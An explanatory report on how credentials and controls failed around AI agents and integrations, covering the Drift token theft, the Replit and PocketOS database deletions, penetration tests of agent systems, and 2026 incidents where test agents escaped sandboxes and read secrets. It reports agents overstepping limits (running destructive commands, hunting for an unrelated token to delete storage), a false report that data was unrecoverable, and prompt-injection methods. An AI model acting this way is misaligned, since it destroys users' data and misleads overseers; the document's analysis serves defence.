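Using a token is safer than sharing a password in some ways, since a customer can limit what the token opens and cancel it without changing anyone's login. But multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, applies when a person logs in to approve the connection, not each time the program uses the token. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual review by Google's incident-response firm, warns that attackers can use stolen tokens without triggering the alerts tied to those checks.

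As with any bearer token, Salesforce could not tell from the token alone whether Drift or a thief was using it.

### From code repositories to customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant in late August to investigate, and published the findings on its *Trust Center*, a page of security notices. Between March and June, attackers had access to the GitHub account where Salesloft kept its code. They downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs. They also explored the systems behind Salesloft and Drift. Then they entered Drift's environment at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens for customers' connections.

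| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion begins |
| 8 August | Earliest known theft from customers' Salesforce records |
| 18 August | Latest known theft |
| 20 August | Salesloft detects a problem and revokes Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 28 August | Google warns that every Drift token may be compromised |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

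About five months passed between the attackers' first access and their detection. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

How the attackers got from GitHub to AWS is also unclear, but Salesloft's final summary gives a strong hint. The attackers used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets, and stole some that were stored as environment variables, the settings a program reads when it runs. Salesloft's repairs included replacing secrets found in its code. Mandiant describes the same route in its annual review, in which intruders search a supplier's code for keys, use them to enter the supplier's cloud, and find its customers' tokens there. If that happened here, keeping cloud keys out of the code would have stopped the attack before it reached any customer.

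Each customer had approved its own connection, but Drift held the tokens for all of them. One intrusion at this supplier therefore let the attackers pass the credential check at hundreds of companies, including some that sell security products. This was a common-cause failure across otherwise largely unrelated organisations.

None of the known steps in the attack involved Drift's model. An ordinary contact form with the same tokens would have exposed the same records. The attackers did use AI to navigate complex business systems and identify valuable database tables, according to a report by the internet company Cloudflare that SiliconANGLE (2026) describes. Even so, Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that it attributes most successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures.

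### Why the theft could look like normal traffic

The attackers had valid tokens and the permissions that customers had already given Drift, so they did not need to guess a password, infect an employee's laptop or find a flaw in Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) cites Joshua Wright, a security specialist, who says that attacks using legitimate access often go undetected because the intruder does only what the real user is allowed to do.

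The traffic also bypassed the customer's network, so a firewall or egress rule at the customer's office could not detect or block it. Drift's requests went to Salesforce from Salesloft's cloud, and the attackers' requests came from rented servers. The customer had to rely on Salesforce's logs, and Cloudflare (2025), whose data the attackers took, says that logs of connections between two outside suppliers can be difficult to capture.

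Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, and Salesforce to manage customer support. According to its reconstruction, the attackers first logged in to its Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on 12 August. Over the next two days, they listed the types of record, retrieved some support cases and checked how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 17 August, they exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. They deleted the export job 24 seconds later, but Cloudflare reconstructed their actions from the remaining logs.

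An alert at the first login would have left four and a half days to stop the export, compared with about three minutes for an alert when the export began.

The attack could have triggered an earlier alert. Salesloft says that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of network addresses. The attackers connected from other addresses, including some on the Tor network, and some of their requests carried unfamiliar software names. Their activity could pass for Drift's if a customer checked only the token and the account, but checking the source addresses as well would have given the customer a good chance of spotting it.

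### The search for more credentials

Larsen and colleagues judge that the attackers mainly wanted to harvest credentials. After copying the records, the attackers searched them for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also observed what appeared to be active scanning of the stolen data for credentials.

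Attackers can find credentials in support records because people paste logs and settings into messages when something is broken. Cloudflare does not ask customers for passwords or keys in support cases, but it found 104 of its own API tokens, which let programs use its services, in the text the attackers had taken. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected with them.

The stolen data varied with what each company kept in Salesforce. Palo Alto Networks lost mostly business contact details, internal sales information and basic support data, according to its *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025). On 4 September, Brightcove added a warning to its *Security Update Salesforce Salesloft Drift Incident* (2025), telling customers to treat any passwords or tokens they had shared with its support staff as compromised.

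The breach could therefore expose companies that had never used Drift, if they had put a password in a support request to a supplier that did. Cloudflare could replace its own tokens, but it could not change a password that a customer had pasted in for another company's service. Cloudflare notified affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the export.

The attackers may have started trying stolen credentials almost at once. On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce records, they tested an invalid Cloudflare token. Cloudflare does not know where they got it, but suggests it may have come from another Drift customer.

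Credentials stolen in the Drift breach may also have led to a second large breach. In November 2025, Salesforce reported unusual activity in applications from Gainsight, another software supplier, and Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce instances, according to CyberScoop. A member of the criminal group ShinyHunters said the group had used secrets from the Drift theft to enter Gainsight, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident*.

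That is plausible, since Mandiant saw attackers in 2025 using credentials they had stolen in earlier intrusions. But the claim comes from the criminals, and their part in the Drift theft is uncertain. Austin Larsen of Google told Krebs on Security in September that there was no compelling evidence linking ShinyHunters to the theft. He said the people claiming responsibility on the messaging service Telegram seemed to know only what was already public.

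### Revocation and the warnings that followed

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on the day Salesloft detected the problem. This closed the attackers' route into Salesforce, but the last known theft had happened two days earlier.

Salesloft's notice that day described the revocation as a precaution and asked administrators to reconnect Drift. As Krebs on Security points out, the notice did not say that anyone had stolen tokens, so customers had little reason to search their support records for exposed passwords. Cloudflare had no indication that its own data might be affected until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it on 23 August.

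Salesloft also said at first that the problem did not affect customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, eight days after the first revocation, Google reported that attackers had used other Drift tokens on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. According to Krebs on Security, the attackers also stole tokens for services such as Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

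Many companies had to act to contain the wider breach. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens it managed centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys and had to revoke those keys themselves at each service. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline, but Salesloft's summary does not cover what the attackers did after 20 August. Drift came back online on 16 September.

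### Okta's restriction on network addresses

Okta, which sells identity and login software, had also connected Drift to Salesforce, and attackers tried to get into its Salesforce account with a stolen Drift token. They failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this the most important control in preventing a breach.

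The restriction still worked after the token was stolen because it checked the IP address each request came from. The attackers could copy the token to their own server, but their requests then came from that server's address, which was not approved. Forging an approved address would have been of little use, because Salesforce would have sent its replies there instead of to the attackers.

It also worked before anyone noticed the attack. Okta found the failed attempts when it searched its logs after learning that Drift had been compromised. Cloudflare, by contrast, began responding six days after the attackers exported its support cases.

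Cloudflare has not said whether it restricted which IP addresses could connect. The attackers logged in from rented servers with Drift's credential, so it seems that no effective restriction limited that credential to Drift's IP addresses. Cloudflare now recommends such limits for all connections with outside suppliers, and the FBI gives similar advice.

A customer can restrict a chatbot's access by network address only if the chatbot's supplier publishes its addresses and the connected service supports the restriction. Drift had published its address ranges before the attack, and Salesforce lets customers restrict connected apps by address, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025). Many other online services do not offer such restrictions. Okta describes restricting access to Salesforce as a significant effort, partly because it also had to route employees' connections through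 a company network. Restricting a chatbot should be easier than restricting travelling staff, because a program usually connects from a fairly fixed range of addresses.

The address restriction still depended partly on Drift's security. If attackers sent requests from inside Drift's cloud, they might have had an approved address as well as a valid token. These attackers had entered that cloud to steal the tokens, but it is not publicly known whether they could have sent requests from it. Okta also supports newer tokens that work only for the program that requested them.

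Okta sells access-control products, so it has a commercial interest in this account. But the attempts it found matched the signs of the attack that Google published, and the explanation fits how the stolen tokens worked. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and says its controls protected it in that breach too. Two attacks on one company are too few to show how often address limits succeed, but they do show that a company can keep its data safe even after a valid token is stolen.

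Sophos (2025), another security company, reduced its exposure by using Drift without a direct connection to Salesforce. According to the same notice, Secureworks had shut down its Drift service and all its connections in April, four months before the thefts from customers began. Giving up an unused connection is easy, but a company that relies on its chatbot to record sales leads would lose part of the service it paid for.

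Such a company could keep the connection but narrow its permissions. Cloudflare used Drift to help website visitors get in touch, but Drift's credential also gave access to the text of Cloudflare's support cases. A token that could only create leads and look up contacts would not have exposed those cases or the 104 API tokens in them. Cloudflare has since used the breach as its example of the danger of giving integrations too many privileges. Narrower permissions would still have left contact details exposed, and might have disabled some of Drift's features.

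## Coding agents and AI workloads that held production credentials

The Drift attackers had to steal tokens to reach other companies' records, but coding agents often have that kind of access from the start because developers run them on machines and platforms that also hold credentials for production systems. In July 2025 and April 2026, agents working on ordinary software projects deleted two companies' production databases. No attacker was involved, and neither agent exploited a software flaw.

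### Replit: a freeze that existed only in the prompt

Replit is an online platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's production database after nine days and more than 100 hours of work. The database held 1,206 executive records and about as many company profiles.

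Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that he had also told the agent not to proceed without human approval. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the warnings were only text for the model to read. The agent kept changing code, and after some database queries returned no results, it ran destructive commands.

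Replit gave its coding agent direct access to the database during development, so the agent did not have to find or steal a credential. At the time, Replit's apps used one database for both testing and live data, though Lemkin's team had assumed there were two. Wiping a test database to start again is routine in development and does little harm, but here the same step destroyed live records.

The data was recoverable. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that could return a project, including its database, to an earlier state. The agent told Lemkin that this would not work and that it had destroyed every version of the database. SaaStr says the agent had no access to the documentation on backups. Lemkin recovered the data manually, but the false answer nearly stopped him from trying.

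SaaStr accuses the agent of lying and trying to conceal the deletion. Fortune leaves open the possibility that the agent did not know about the recovery options. The agent's statements are poor evidence either way. It told Lemkin it had destroyed "months of work" on a project that was nine days old, and it explained the deletion by saying it had panicked. A model asked to explain a mistake will usually produce a plausible story, which may have little to do with the cause.

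Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. In a 20 July post that NDTV reproduced, he said Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. Replit now documents a restore history for each database. If the databases had been separate in July, the agent's commands would have wiped test data.

Masad also promised a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a code freeze, and considers the lack of an enforceable freeze a problem across vibe-coding platforms.

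### PocketOS: a token meant for domain names

Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident the next day in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, responded with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The posts differ on Railway's tokens and backups but give the same account of how the agent deleted the data.

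The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tests changes before release, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single request. The volume held the production database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

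Crane says the agent was told to avoid destructive actions in both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. The rule the agent later quoted prohibited destructive git commands. The deletion went through Railway's API, so it violated the intent of that rule but not its wording. Crane concludes that prompts can only guide a model, so the services it calls must enforce the limits. The Replit case supports this, since the agent there ignored eleven warnings.

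Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete storage. He wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab contradicts this. He says customers could restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that Crane's token had the broadest scope available, which covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

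A narrower token might not have protected the production database. The restrictions Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens limit where a token works, but not what it can do there. If Crane had created a token for managing domains and restricted it to the production environment, it could apparently still have deleted the database. A token restricted to staging could not have deleted the production database, but it also could not have managed the live site's domains.

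To guard against accidental deletion, Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the API, where deletions took effect immediately. Railway had built the API for deployment scripts and similar programs, whose requests are assumed to be intentional.

The deletion also seemed to destroy the volume's backups, leaving PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

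But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's request had only made the backups look unavailable. Crane had reasonably but wrongly concluded that the data was gone, because more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both told ABC News that Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of Cooper becoming involved (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the restoration was apparently complete. Most of the disruption therefore came from waiting for someone at Railway who knew about the disaster backups and could use them. Crane says he had tagged Cooper in a public post within ten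 minutes of the deletion.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups as well.

### Four ways credentials fail

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) sorts the credential failures around agents into four classes. It proposes a new way for agents to prove their identity, which Ganesan has not yet fully built, but the classes are useful without it.

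If an agent can read a secret, any other program running beside it can usually read and copy that secret. The PocketOS token was one such secret. Text that misleads an agent can also defeat safeguards that run inside the agent's own process. The freeze at Replit was weaker than those safeguards because it relied on the model to obey.

A credential has over-broad scope when it allows far more than the task needs or lasts far longer. The last class is missing attribution, where a service cannot distinguish an agent's actions from its user's and nothing links an action to the person who authorised it. Railway's API handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from a deployment script.

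Ganesan describes five incidents and gives a root cause for each. They fit the classes as follows.

| Incident | What happened | Closest failure class |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub prompt injection, 2025 | Malicious text in a public repository led an agent to publish the contents of private ones | Over-broad scope: one token opened every repository the user could reach |
| Comment and Control, 2026 | The title of a proposed code change hijacked several agents in automated build systems, and they leaked secrets | Secrets the agent could read |
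| Coding-agent exploits, 2025–2026 | Material in repositories leaked tokens or bypassed trust prompts, and agents' write limits failed | Safeguards inside the agent |
| Nx "s1ngularity", 2025 | Malicious packages took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools installed there to search | Secrets any local program could read |
| Shai-Hulud worm, 2025–2026 | Self-spreading malware stole publishing tokens and added itself to its victims' packages | Readable secrets and over-broad scope: the tokens were long-lived and worked from any machine |

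Missing attribution is not among the five root causes. Poor attribution makes an incident harder to investigate but rarely causes one. The table also cannot show which failure is most common, because Ganesan chose incidents that illustrated different mechanisms. In the last two incidents, malware stole the credentials, and the Shai-Hulud worm did not need an agent.

Ganesan cites an Astrix Security analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. It found that 88% of the servers needed credentials. 53% used static API keys or personal access tokens, which generally work until someone revokes or replaces them, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

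This sample covers only open-source servers as of 2025, and the percentages count an abandoned hobby project the same as a server that thousands of companies run. They show what developers were publishing, which may differ from what most working agents use. A static key can also have narrow permissions and be well guarded, and the Drift breach showed that OAuth tokens can be stolen in bulk.

Ganesan also cites better evidence of exposure, a survey of public GitHub by the security company GitGuardian. It found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. That is a serious number of working keys, but very small compared with the 28.65 million newly leaked secrets of all kinds that the survey counted in 2025.

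### Penetration tests on two proprietary systems

Open-source projects may have weaker security than commercial products that go through formal review. In 2025, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research looked for the same weaknesses in two unnamed proprietary agent systems. They used penetration tests, which are authorized attacks meant to find a system's flaws, and reported the work in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026).

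The first system was an assistant that helps developers fix bugs reported on GitHub. When a repository's owner tags a bug report, one or more agents look for the faulty code, and others can draft a fix. A judging step follows each stage. The testers had the source code and a copy of the service in an isolated environment. They considered two kinds of attacker, an owner with full control of a repository and an outsider who could only read code and post bug reports.

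An outsider could put instructions in a bug report that the agents received but a person reading the page could not see. The assistant often treated a report as true even when the code contradicted it. Its command tool checked each command against lists of permitted and forbidden patterns, but some permitted commands could start others, so the outsider could run their own code on the hosting system.

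Once past the command tool, the testers opened a connection from the container to an outside server and could reach internal storage holding copies of other customers' repositories. An attacker could thus use a single bug report to get past the owner's approval, the command filter, the container and the network boundary. The owner's consent means little if the owner cannot see the instructions, though the assistant's developers had argued that an owner who tags a report consents to "any and all actions performed by the agent".

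The second system was a platform that let customers build chatbots from ready-made tools, including one that ran Python code and one for creating new tools. Its developers put few restrictions on this code because they saw the platform as a place to experiment, and they assumed customers would add protections before using a chatbot in production.

The container that ran the code had no limits on outbound connections. It also held leftover certificates and details of internal services. Because it kept data between sessions, one customer might have been able to read another's files. In one test, the model identified the requested code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway. A debugging feature also let customers run code without involving the model, so even a model that always refused dangerous requests would not have protected the system.

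Existing monitoring did not flag the malicious activity because the activity came from trusted internal services rather than outside addresses. Checking source addresses might have exposed the Drift thieves, but it does not detect an attacker acting through an agent that already runs inside the network. The systems also did not always log the agent's steps, which would have made it harder to work out afterwards why the agent acted as it did.

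Two tests are too few to show how common these flaws are, and they show what an attacker could have done rather than actual harm. Access to the source code sped up the work, though Eykholt and colleagues say a determined attacker could have managed without it. The findings are still good evidence that formal review does not reliably catch basic mistakes in isolation and network control.

In February 2026, the same researchers examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, to see whether agent security had improved. OpenClaw had gained many defences, including sandboxes and allowlists. But its main session ran outside the sandbox by default with the user's privileges, so a hijacked agent could in theory rewrite its settings and turn off its protections. The allowlists had also become so complicated that users could easily misconfigure them.

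### 86 seconds in a Kubernetes cluster

*Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs the theft of credentials from an AI workload, using records from Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service. Identity credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived in a pod (a small group of containers) running an AI model. The attack did not rely on a catalogued software vulnerability or on escaping the container.

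The attack succeeded because each step looked like normal work. AI workloads install packages while running, thousands of times a day across large clusters, and security teams have learned to ignore these installs. The package then requested credentials from the cloud's metadata service, which Hugging Face's containers could also reach in July. Legitimate AI programs make the same request in the same form, so the call looked routine in the logs.

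According to Sharma and Sedai, one such pod can hold credentials for other services in the cluster, for the pipeline that builds and releases software, and for the organisation's Azure cloud account. An attacker who gets into the pod can therefore skip several of the steps normally needed to get from a first break-in to control of other systems. The researchers also found that 51% of the workload identities (accounts that belong to programs instead of people) they observed were completely inactive. Attackers can still abuse an inactive account, and its owner may be less likely to notice.

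In this case, the malicious package, not an agent, stole the credentials. Any container with the same permissions would have been as useful to the attacker. AI workloads are relevant here because they tend to collect powerful credentials and their ordinary behaviour includes actions that would look suspicious in other workloads.

Sharma and Sedai do not name the organisation or describe what the thieves did with the credentials. They say most breaches still take hours or days. They also work on Microsoft's cloud security product, so they have an interest in showing that such attacks need specialised detection. Still, nobody could have received an alert, understood it and revoked the credentials in the 86 seconds they report. Only a control already in place, such as an identity with fewer permissions or a block on unapproved packages, could have reduced the damage.

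### Ordinary errors in faster hands

All these cases involved mistakes that security engineers knew well before anyone used AI agents, such as failing to separate test data from live data or leaving a powerful key in a file. Eykholt and colleagues argue that many vulnerabilities in agent systems belong to familiar classes, and the deletions at Replit and PocketOS fit that view. The fixes are not specific to AI either. Railway's 48-hour delay protects a customer equally well from an agent, a faulty script or an employee's mistake.

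Some of the evidence that agents have changed the problem is weaker than it looks, especially the figures on speed. At PocketOS, a person who pasted in the same request would have deleted the database just as fast. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, but an ordinary delete command can work that fast too. Microsoft's figure of 86 seconds is for malware rather than an agent.

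The agent at PocketOS saved time before the deletion by not stopping to ask anyone. After a failed login, it searched for another key and then made an irreversible request. An employee with the same problem would probably have asked a colleague before using a token from an unrelated file to delete storage. Abdelwahab similarly argues that a person who runs a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. Railway has an interest in blaming the agent, but its account of what happened agrees with Crane's on this point.

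Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, use the term "harmful misoperation" for cases where an agent turns an unclear goal into an irreversible action that its user never intended. They say the weaknesses in how organisations deploy agents are familiar but more consequential, because an agent can act immediately on whatever access it has. Their argument is persuasive, though it rests on an analysis of how such agents work, not on a comparison with human error rates.

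It is harder to tell whether agents make these errors more frequent. Reports continue to appear, such as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, but striking failures attract coverage, and none of these accounts includes how many agent sessions ended safely or how often people make the same mistakes. The number of errors could also rise because companies use more agents, even if an agent is no more likely than a person to make one.

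The people using agents have changed too. Railway says its customers now have a much wider range of experience than the engineers it first built for, and Replit's agent lets people create an app without a developer. These users are less likely to know to check whether test and live data share a database. Some of the increase, if there is one, may therefore come from inexperienced users and products with unsafe defaults.

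The best reason to think agents do raise the risk is how the PocketOS agent got its token. The token could delete the production database from the day Crane created it, but he used it only for domains and did not know what else it could do. An agent that searches files for any key that might let it finish its task is much more likely to find such a token and use the permissions its owner overlooked.

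## How the failures combined: shared dependencies, missed signals and lost time

In each of the ten cases below, at least two controls failed or were missing. The time to containment runs from the first known unauthorised action until someone stopped the activity, unless an entry gives another starting point.

| Case | First failure | Credential used | First signal | Who could stop the work | Time to containment | A control that held |
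|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server, April–July 2026 | Separate runs could leave files on one server | Shared package credential, then an administrator's | Staff saw agents' messages in late May | OpenAI's on-call staff | 76 days, and then only until 8 July | Sandboxes had no direct internet connection |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unsafe processing of uploaded datasets | Exposed user tokens, then production credentials | Alerts that staff did not connect in time | Hugging Face, by cutting access; OpenAI, by ending runs | About 57 hours from the first leak of production credentials | No altered code reached released software |
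| OpenAI's cluster, 19 July 2026 | A stolen signing key still worked | The signing key, then cloud credentials | Alert at 12:03 UTC | OpenAI's responders | 5 h 34 min from the alert until staff began stopping runs | Monitoring raised the alert |
| Anthropic's hacking tests, 2026 | Open internet connection | Passwords and keys the models found | None while the tests ran | Anthropic and Irregular | Nobody stopped the runs; discovery took up to about seven months | PyPI removed a malicious package within an hour |
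| Google's Gemini tests, May 2026 | Open internet connection | A guessed password and exposed credentials | Not public | Google and Irregular | Not public | Gemini stopped after getting in, according to Google |
| AISI's hacking test, July 2026 | Unrestricted internet access, granted on purpose | Accounts the agents opened | Data leaving through Tor | AISI | Up to three days, plus an hour | A maintainer refused the malicious code |
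| Anthropic's false police tip, July 2026 | The agent could submit forms on live sites | None | None at the time | Anthropic | 72 days | The police website marked the tip as spam |
| Drift, 2025 | Attackers entered Salesloft's code repositories | Stolen customer tokens | Salesloft detected a problem on 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | About five months; 12 days from the first known theft | Okta's limit on network addresses |
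| Replit, July 2025 | The code freeze existed only in the prompt | Database access that came with the product | None reported before the deletion | The user | Not public | Rollback could restore the data |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A broad token lay in an unrelated file | That token | None before the deletion | PocketOS and Railway | Too late after nine seconds; data restored in about two days | Railway's off-site backups |

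In four of these cases, the control that worked belonged to an outsider: PyPI, the open-source maintainer, the Philadelphia police or Okta. Their checks kept working because they did not depend on whatever had failed elsewhere. But outsiders' controls were not reliably better. The owner of the hacked application at Modal had required no login, and two of the companies Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusion.

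The number of attempts a control blocks is a poor measure of how well it protects what is behind it. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys. The agents still read one stored object, which contained 136 keys.

### One fault behind several failures

OpenAI's network limits, credential checks and separation between runs all depended on one package server. That server also stored container images, the packaged files from which containers start. In July, agents replaced its copy of a trusted test image with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the substitute. If one had, the agents would have controlled the machine they were supposed to attack, which could have compromised the test as well.

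Several failures can also stem from one belief, such as Anthropic's assumption that its test environments were sealed. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in software written by AI agents, a "model gap" between the environment a check assumes and the real one. Even a formal proof of a program's correctness holds only for the assumed environment, and adding more reviewing agents cannot remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete description.

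A single goal can also weaken several controls at once. AISI wanted to measure its models at their best, and this weakened both the developers' classifiers and the limits on internet access in the same test.

METR (2026) reported a smaller example among its own security incidents. In March, one of its researchers ran agents on a cloud machine that outsiders could reach but not use without a Google login. The app on the machine, written largely by AI, had a flaw that made it fail open, meaning that it let everyone in when its login check broke. This one flaw removed the barrier without giving any sign, and someone then stole a key for METR's account with access to public AI models. METR believes the attackers did not reach its sensitive data, though some sensitive model output was accessible in principle.

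### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose an agent has three controls, each of which can contain it alone and fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a compromised server, disables all three at once 5% of the time. Call the chance of the shared cause c, and let q be the chance that a given control fails separately when the shared cause is absent. All three can fail together in two ways. The shared cause occurs, with chance c, or it does not occur and each control fails anyway, with chance (1 − c)q³. The chance of joint failure is the sum:

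c + (1 − c)q³

Each control still fails 10% of the time overall, so c + (1 − c)q = 0.10. With c = 0.05, q is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. The probability that all three fail together is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5%, which is 50 times as high as before. Testing the controls one at a time would not reveal this increase, because each would still fail 10% of the time.

Adding a fourth control that depends on the same server would leave the chance of all the controls failing together at 5%. If the fourth control failed just as often as the others but shared no dependencies with them, that chance would fall to 0.5%. With only the original three controls, reducing the probability of the shared cause from 5% to 1% would lower the chance of joint failure to about 1.1%, even if each control still failed as often overall.

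These percentages are illustrative. Nobody has published how often shared causes disable the controls around AI agents, and ten cases are far too few to estimate it. The argument does not need exact figures, because a shared cause accounts for most of the risk whenever it is much more likely than three separate failures at once.

### Interpreting a first warning

A shared cause also makes a single failure stronger evidence that the other controls have failed. If the three controls fail independently, someone who finds one broken has a 1% chance of finding that the other two have failed too. With the shared cause in the example, the chance is about 50%.

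On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using the package server to move through the internal network. The server also checked credentials, so the failed network limit was a reason to suspect that the credential check had failed too. That check had in fact failed the evening before.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google incidents and lists six warning signs to track together: repeated failure at a task, probing of boundaries, unexpected outside contact, communication between runs, changes in privileges and loss of monitoring. Software would combine these signs to estimate the chance that an agent is about to cross a boundary. Work would pause for review if the estimate passed one threshold, and all related runs would end if it passed a higher one.

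By 27 June, people at OpenAI had seen at least three of the six items on Raftari's list (probing, outside contact and communication between runs), though it is unclear whether any one person had seen all three. This match is weak evidence for the list, because Raftari drew it up after studying these incidents. A fair test would apply the list to new cases and count the false alarms, which could be common in hacking tests where agents are supposed to probe systems.

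Raftari concludes that organisations had signals but did not connect them to any duty to act, so missing records were not the main problem. That conclusion fits OpenAI in June well, but not the police tip or most of Anthropic's tests, where nobody was looking at the records.

### Response as a race

Monitoring prevents harm only if people can finish responding before the harm occurs:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm

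The total on the left and the time to harm must be measured from the same event. The comparison below starts each measurement at an event someone could have noticed.

| Case | Clock starts | Time to serious harm | Time to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 19 July | Monitoring alert | 2 h 40 min, when agents read 956 secrets | 5 h 34 min |
| Hugging Face | First leak of production credentials | About 18 hours, when an agent took a credential for several clusters | About 57 hours |
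| Cloudflare, in the Drift breach | Attackers' first login | Four and a half days, when they exported support cases | Seven to eight days, when Salesloft revoked the tokens |
| AI workload on Microsoft's Kubernetes service | Malicious package arrives | 86 seconds, when credentials left the cluster | Not public |
| PocketOS | Deletion request | Nine seconds | Not possible in time |

On 19 July, OpenAI had already detected the activity when the time available to protect the secrets began to run. To protect them, the company would have had to decide and stop the activity in less than half the time it took. Hugging Face and Cloudflare had much longer. An ordinary on-call team can revoke a credential in 18 hours, let alone four and a half days, but at both companies most of that time passed before anyone recognised the attack.

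AISI's delay was almost entirely in detection. If its staff had taken half an hour instead of an hour to end the test, the whole episode would have been less than 1% shorter. People outside the test gave them more time by rejecting the agent's code.

At PocketOS and in the Kubernetes theft, no team could have intervened in time without a control already in place or a delay like the one Railway now applies to deletions. Raftari calls this problem "intervention latency" and argues that, for consequential actions, the system must pause before the agent crosses the boundary.

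He would compare staff's response time with the shortest time in which an agent has caused harm, using realistic numbers of agents running at once. The number of agents greatly affects the risk. If each agent has a 1% chance of doing serious damage before staff can respond, the chance that at least one of 700 agents succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. Roughly that many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The calculation treats the agents as independent, which they were not, but it shows why an average response time can be misleading.

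The inequality also includes only a single moment of harm, although harm accumulates in most breaches. A team that misses the first theft can therefore still prevent the next one. Hugging Face cut access too late to protect its credentials, but soon enough that no altered code reached its users.

### The Swiss cheese model and its critics

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied industrial and transport accidents, developed the best-known model of how layered controls fail together. He set out the underlying theory in *Human Error* (1990) and later drew each layer of defence as a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes for its weaknesses. In this model, an accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice.

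Reason thought the holes had two sources. Active failures are mistakes or rule-breaking by people directly involved, such as a pilot or a nurse. Latent conditions are weaknesses that earlier decisions left in a system, and they can go unnoticed for years. He also thought the holes open, close and move over time.

The term "latent conditions" fits these cases well. An error in setting up an account at Hugging Face gave one credential control of several clusters, and the PocketOS token had been able to delete storage since the day its owner created it. OpenAI also warns that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to create a security gap.

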